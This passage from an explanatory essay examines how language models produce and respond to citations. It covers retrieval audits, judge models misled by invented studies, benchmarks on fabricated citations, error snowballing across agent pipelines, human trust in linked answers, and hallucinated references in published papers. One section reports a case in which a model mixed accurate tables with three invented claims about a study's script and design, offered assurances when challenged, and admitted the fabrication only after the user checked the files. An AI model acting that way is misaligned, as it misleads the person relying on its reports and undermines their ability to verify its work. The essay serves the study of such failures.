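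Even the 2024 paper's abstract describes the 57% figure too broadly by applying it to citations in general. The figure is the share of deliberately altered passages that Command R+ cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that it added after it had produced an answer. The supporting passage could still be among the documents, so the model might have taken its answer from there and then also cited the altered passage. In a passage about large penguins, the added words "Emperor penguin" might even look like relevant evidence. The result shows that a matching phrase can lead the model to cite a passage, especially one on the right topic, but not how often the model answered from memory.

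The first test, changing the fact, is closer to what most people mean by relying on a source. A user can try it by replacing the key number in the cited passage and asking the question again in a fresh context. If the model gives the old number and still cites the passage, the passage didn't produce the answer. If it gives the new number, it can use the passage, although it might also have given the original number without it.

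A post-rationalised citation, which the model finds after settling on its answer, is as useful as any other to a reader who plans to check the claim, provided it supports that claim. Such citations are more dangerous when the source is hard to interpret, as in law or medicine, because the reader may trust a summary partly on the assumption that the model worked from the source. Having the model quote before it answers should reduce this danger but can't remove it, since the model sees the question before choosing quotations and may already favour an answer.

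### Checking the files

Agents that search folders of documents have more chances to go wrong, because they also have to decide which files to open. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, audited six leading models on this kind of work in September 2026. The audit used invented financial documents and 41 questions, most of which required combining facts from several files. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant files available, and three times with those files mixed among many others. With each answer, it had to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 and list the files it had used.

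Every model was less accurate with the full folder (67% to 81%) than with only the relevant files (83% to 89%). The models' confidence scores gave little indication of these errors. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers from the full folder a score of at least 90, with an average of 98, but only 81% of those answers were correct.

The exact figures are uncertain. Sánchez later found that the grading program had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, and that two questions were inconsistent with their source documents. Without those two questions, the fall in accuracy was statistically clear for only two of the six models. Every condition also required a list of files, so the audit can't show whether demanding the list made the answers better or worse.

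Sánchez argues that each claim needs a receipt, meaning a pointer to a specific place in a fixed file that someone else can open and compare with the claim. A list of files isn't enough, because it doesn't show which file supports which statement. An ordinary citation may not be enough either, if the reader can't get the source or the page has changed since it was cited.

An incident during the writing of the paper shows why this should apply to every claim. Sánchez was working with Claude Fable 5, one of the six models in the audit. The model presented accurate tables from the result files and, in the same tone, three claims it had made up. It misdescribed what one of the project's scripts did, stated that the study had no test involving long chains of facts, and predicted reviewers' objections based on a study design it hadn't checked.

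Sánchez noticed that the model's account of the design was inconsistent and challenged it. The model offered assurances, but Sánchez didn't accept them and settled the matter by opening the source documents. The model admitted that "the tables were real; the fabrications were mine" only then, about 50 minutes after the first false claim.

We can't tell from a single case how often such inventions occur. Questioning helped, because the inconsistencies gave Sánchez a reason to look. But the model's admission added little, because the files had already shown that the claims were false and models sometimes admit to errors they didn't make. The accurate tables may have made the invented explanations more believable. Someone who checked a few numbers against the result files and found them correct might have trusted the description of the script without opening the script.

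## What invented evidence does to the checker that receives it

Many readers of a model's answer never open its citations, including some other models that grade, summarise or build on the answer. If these readers treat a citation as a reason to believe a claim, an invented citation can do more harm than a claim with no citation.

How much a citation should count depends on how often true and false answers come with one. By Bayes' rule,

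odds after seeing the citation = odds before × P(citation | true) / P(citation | false)

Suppose a reader gives an answer a 70% chance of being true, which is odds of 7 to 3. If the prompt required a citation and the model always complies, true and false answers are equally likely to have one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 70%. A reader who assumes that true answers are twice as likely to have a citation will move to 14 to 3, or 82%, and would have been better off without the citation. Requiring a citation removes any information that its presence might have given if it were voluntary, and the reader can recover that information only by checking the citation.

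### Models that judge answers

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Naboulsi's crude evaluator preferred answers with more references, but it could use only surface features. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested capable models that could also use their own knowledge.

Each judge chose between a true and a false answer to 500 questions, many of them about common misconceptions. Another model had rewritten the false answers to include invented studies and scholarly jargon. One question asked what happens if you leave your phone charging past 100%. The true answer was that nothing in particular happens, while the false one cited a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." to claim that the phone dies. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the true answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is barely better than chance.

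The rewriting also made the true answers sound casual or unsure, so the citations may not explain every error. But in a companion test, the false answers sounded certain, the true ones sounded hesitant, and neither had citations. The same judges were right 92% to 99% of the time, so hesitant wording alone did little harm.

Warning the judges that fake citations don't make an answer more correct raised the three scores to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%. These gains probably overstate how useful the warning would be elsewhere, because the answer with citations was always the false one. A judge that always picked the other answer would have scored 100%. Where some citations are real, the same warning could lead a judge to discount good evidence.

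Reviewing the choice afterwards corrected 28 of Opus's 106 initial wrong choices, while the warning corrected 62. Opus typically recognised during the review that the cited evidence was worthless, but kept its choice because the answer seemed more relevant to the question.

### Citations attached to true and false claims

Two benchmarks put a claim and a citation in the prompt and measure how the model responds. They help explain what happens when a model receives invented evidence, but not whether asking a model for evidence causes it to invent some.

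*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis and Clustering* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) introduced FalseCite, a set of 82,000 false claims. Three older models were tested on claims with no citation, with a random source and with a source suited to the topic. GPT-4o-mini gave false responses 24% of the time without a citation, 64% with a random source and 61% with a suitable one. The corresponding rates were 35%, 53% and 46% for Mistral-7B, and 62%, 78% and 71% for Falcon-7B.

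These rates depend on grading by GPT-4.1, which had no web access and was 75.2% accurate on an existing hallucination test. In one example, Mistral-7B cited the *Wall Street Journal* for the claim that the Golden State Warriors basketball team plays only in California. The newspaper had published no such article and the team also plays elsewhere, but GPT-4.1 accepted the response. Mao and colleagues attribute the error to the plausible citation, although GPT-4.1's stated reason was that the team plays its home games in California. GPT-4.1 also marked some responses false because their sources were implausible, which may partly explain why random sources produced the highest rates.

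FalseCite contains only false claims, so it can't show how a citation affects a model's response to a true claim. AuthorityBench, which Khurana and colleagues published in June 2026, has 220,564 prompts that combine true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Three models received the full set and four received a balanced subset of 15,000 prompts. Another model, Qwen3-8B, had the correct label for each claim and judged whether the response was false.

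| Model | Errors on true claims with a fabricated citation | Increase over no citation | Effect of a fabricated citation on false claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 points | Fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 points | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 points | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 points | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 points | More errors |
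| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 points | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 points | No clear change |

On false claims, the reductions ranged from 6.5 to 13.9 points, and the increases were at most 4.6.

Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority. This is hard to accept, because a model that deferred to a citation supporting a true claim would be right. The three models whose errors on true claims increased most also made fewer errors on false ones, as if a citation made them more likely to reject any claim. If so, attaching an invented reference to a correct answer could lead a checker to reject it. Alternatively, the models may have accepted the claims but invented details about the cited studies, which the judge could also count as errors. A single label for each response can't distinguish these explanations.

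Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by 2.8 to 15.6 points. The models were therefore reacting at least partly to the presence of a citation, real or not. The prestige of the cited journal made no consistent difference.

Error rates were highest for general knowledge, where Llama erred on 78% of true claims with fabricated citations. But the source of those claims had no structured citations, so the researchers filled in authors, venues and years from the other three subjects. The "real" citations in this set are therefore to publications about something else. Comparing real with fabricated citations means little here, and it would be sensible for a model to object to the mismatch, even if the judge counted that as an error.

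Khurana and colleagues also say that true claims with fabricated citations produced the most errors in every model, but their own figures contradict this. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24% of those claims and 42% of false claims with no citation.

### Errors passed from one agent to the next

When several agents work in sequence, each may treat the previous one's output as fact. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong numbers, rather than false citations, in a four-agent financial pipeline. They inserted the errors after the first agent had extracted figures from company filings. The second agent then calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the fourth reviewed it without access to the filings.

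In an example from Singh and Pawar, an error changes Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The second agent uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the third attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the analysis for its sound reasoning. The number, trend and cause in the final report appear to support one another, although all three depend on the same error.

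GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without the correct figures, detected 72.0% of the planted errors after the first stage, 60.4% after the second, 53.2% after the third and 50.9% after the last. The detection rate of a program that had the correct figures fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. After the last stage, both missed the same 23.7% of the errors.

Some of this decline may be harmless. In another version of the pipeline, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no checks, only 60.7% of the planted numbers were still in the final report. A checker can't detect a number that a later agent has left out, though conclusions based on it may remain.

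Singh and Pawar used the Gemini pipeline to compare checking after every agent with checking only at the end. With repeated checks, 16.2% of the planted numbers survived, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end. They conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether anyone checks at all. But the final check could only report errors, while the earlier ones passed corrections to the next agent, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a check's timing from the effect of being able to act on its results.

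The catch rates at each stage have a similar problem. The program caught 75.4% of the planted errors after the first agent, 51.7% after the second and 10.7% after the third. Singh and Pawar take this to mean that errors become almost impossible to recover. But only 24.6% of the planted errors remained by the third check, partly because the earlier checks had removed others. As a share of the errors still present, the three rates are roughly 78%, 74% and 43%. Detection still gets harder once an agent has turned the figures into a narrative, but by much less than the original rates suggest.

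A writing agent could likewise reduce exact references and quotations to "research shows". A program can look up a reference or match a quotation against its source, but not after this rewriting, so it makes sense to check them beforehand.

### Human readers

Citations also increase people's trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 US adults, using Google's AI-generated answers to questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Reference links increased participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Invented or broken links had as much effect as valid ones. The experiment did not compare true answers with false ones.

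Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that the quality of the links affected trust. They had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Some participants received random links taken from other people's questions. After they adjusted for demographics, valid citations added 0.39 points and random ones 0.13. Ding and colleagues say that even random citations increased trust, but their regression compares random links with valid ones, not directly with no links.

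Participants hovered over a link to see its address for only 9.8% of the answers that had links. When they checked random links this way, they gave the answers an average trust rating of 7.55, which was not significantly different from the rating for answers without links. Checking may have removed the undeserved trust, or the people who checked may have been more suspicious to begin with.

Real sources can help readers reject a false answer. In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered hard two-option questions with help from a model that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often they agreed with the model.

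| What came with the model's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so readers who opened them could see when they contradicted the model. Readers can't catch the model's errors this way when the source is invented. Explanations, by contrast, made people agree with the model more often whether it was right or wrong, and adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit when the model was wrong.

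None of these three experiments varied both whether the answer was true and whether its sources existed, so they don't show how much more often people accept a false answer when it has an invented citation.

People may also fail to learn from experience that a model is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed questions with assistants that argued for particular answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. The experiments did not test citations, but a reader who never looks up a citation gets no feedback either.

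### Invented references in published papers

Invented references also get past authors, editors and reviewers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, an audit from May 2026, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. It estimates that these four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

The researchers did not identify those citations one by one. They searched two scholarly indexes for each title, used a language model to remove items that were not academic works, and looked up the remaining titles on Google Scholar. They took the unmatched rate from before ChatGPT as the baseline for ordinary matching errors and counted only the excess:

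estimated hallucinated citations = (current unmatched rate − baseline rate) × number of references

In August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, and totaled about 12,700 citations across the four collections. The data end that month, so the annual figure assumes the trend continued until December. PubMed Central contributed nearly two thirds of the August total, although the researchers examined only a 10% sample of its papers. The method also assumes ordinary matching errors have not become more common since 2022.

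Another audit of PubMed Central found far fewer fabricated references. Tay, a librarian who reviewed several such audits, reports that a letter in *The Lancet* found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. In the larger audit, 0.27% of references in August were fabricated. At about 51 references per paper, that is almost 1,400 per 10,000 papers, or 27 times as many. One likely reason for the gap is that the *Lancet* audit covered only references with PubMed identifiers, which many invented references may lack. Both audits found a steep rise, but the total is much less certain than a figure as exact as 146,932 suggests.

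The larger audit also can't show which prompts caused the increase, because the researchers had no record of what authors asked a model to do. Papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references, and the correlation across arXiv's subfields was 0.44. AI is therefore a likely cause, but authors may have demanded citations, asked for a finished literature review, or copied references from someone else's paper. The count also excludes inventions that authors caught before submitting, so it doesn't measure how often models fabricate.

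Existing safeguards miss most of these references. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations submitted to arXiv passed moderation. When bioRxiv preprints later appeared in journals, 85.3% of their suspected hallucinations remained. Tay reports that arXiv may now ban authors for a year if their papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references.

Fabricated references that get published also make later checks less reliable. Tay notes that search tools which verify citations automatically depend on the quality of their index, so a fake record in the index could pass. Google Scholar already lists a growing number of works that other papers cite but the researchers could not trace to any real publication. The researchers' own audit accepted a title as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing it, so an invented reference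 could pass once enough authors had copied it.
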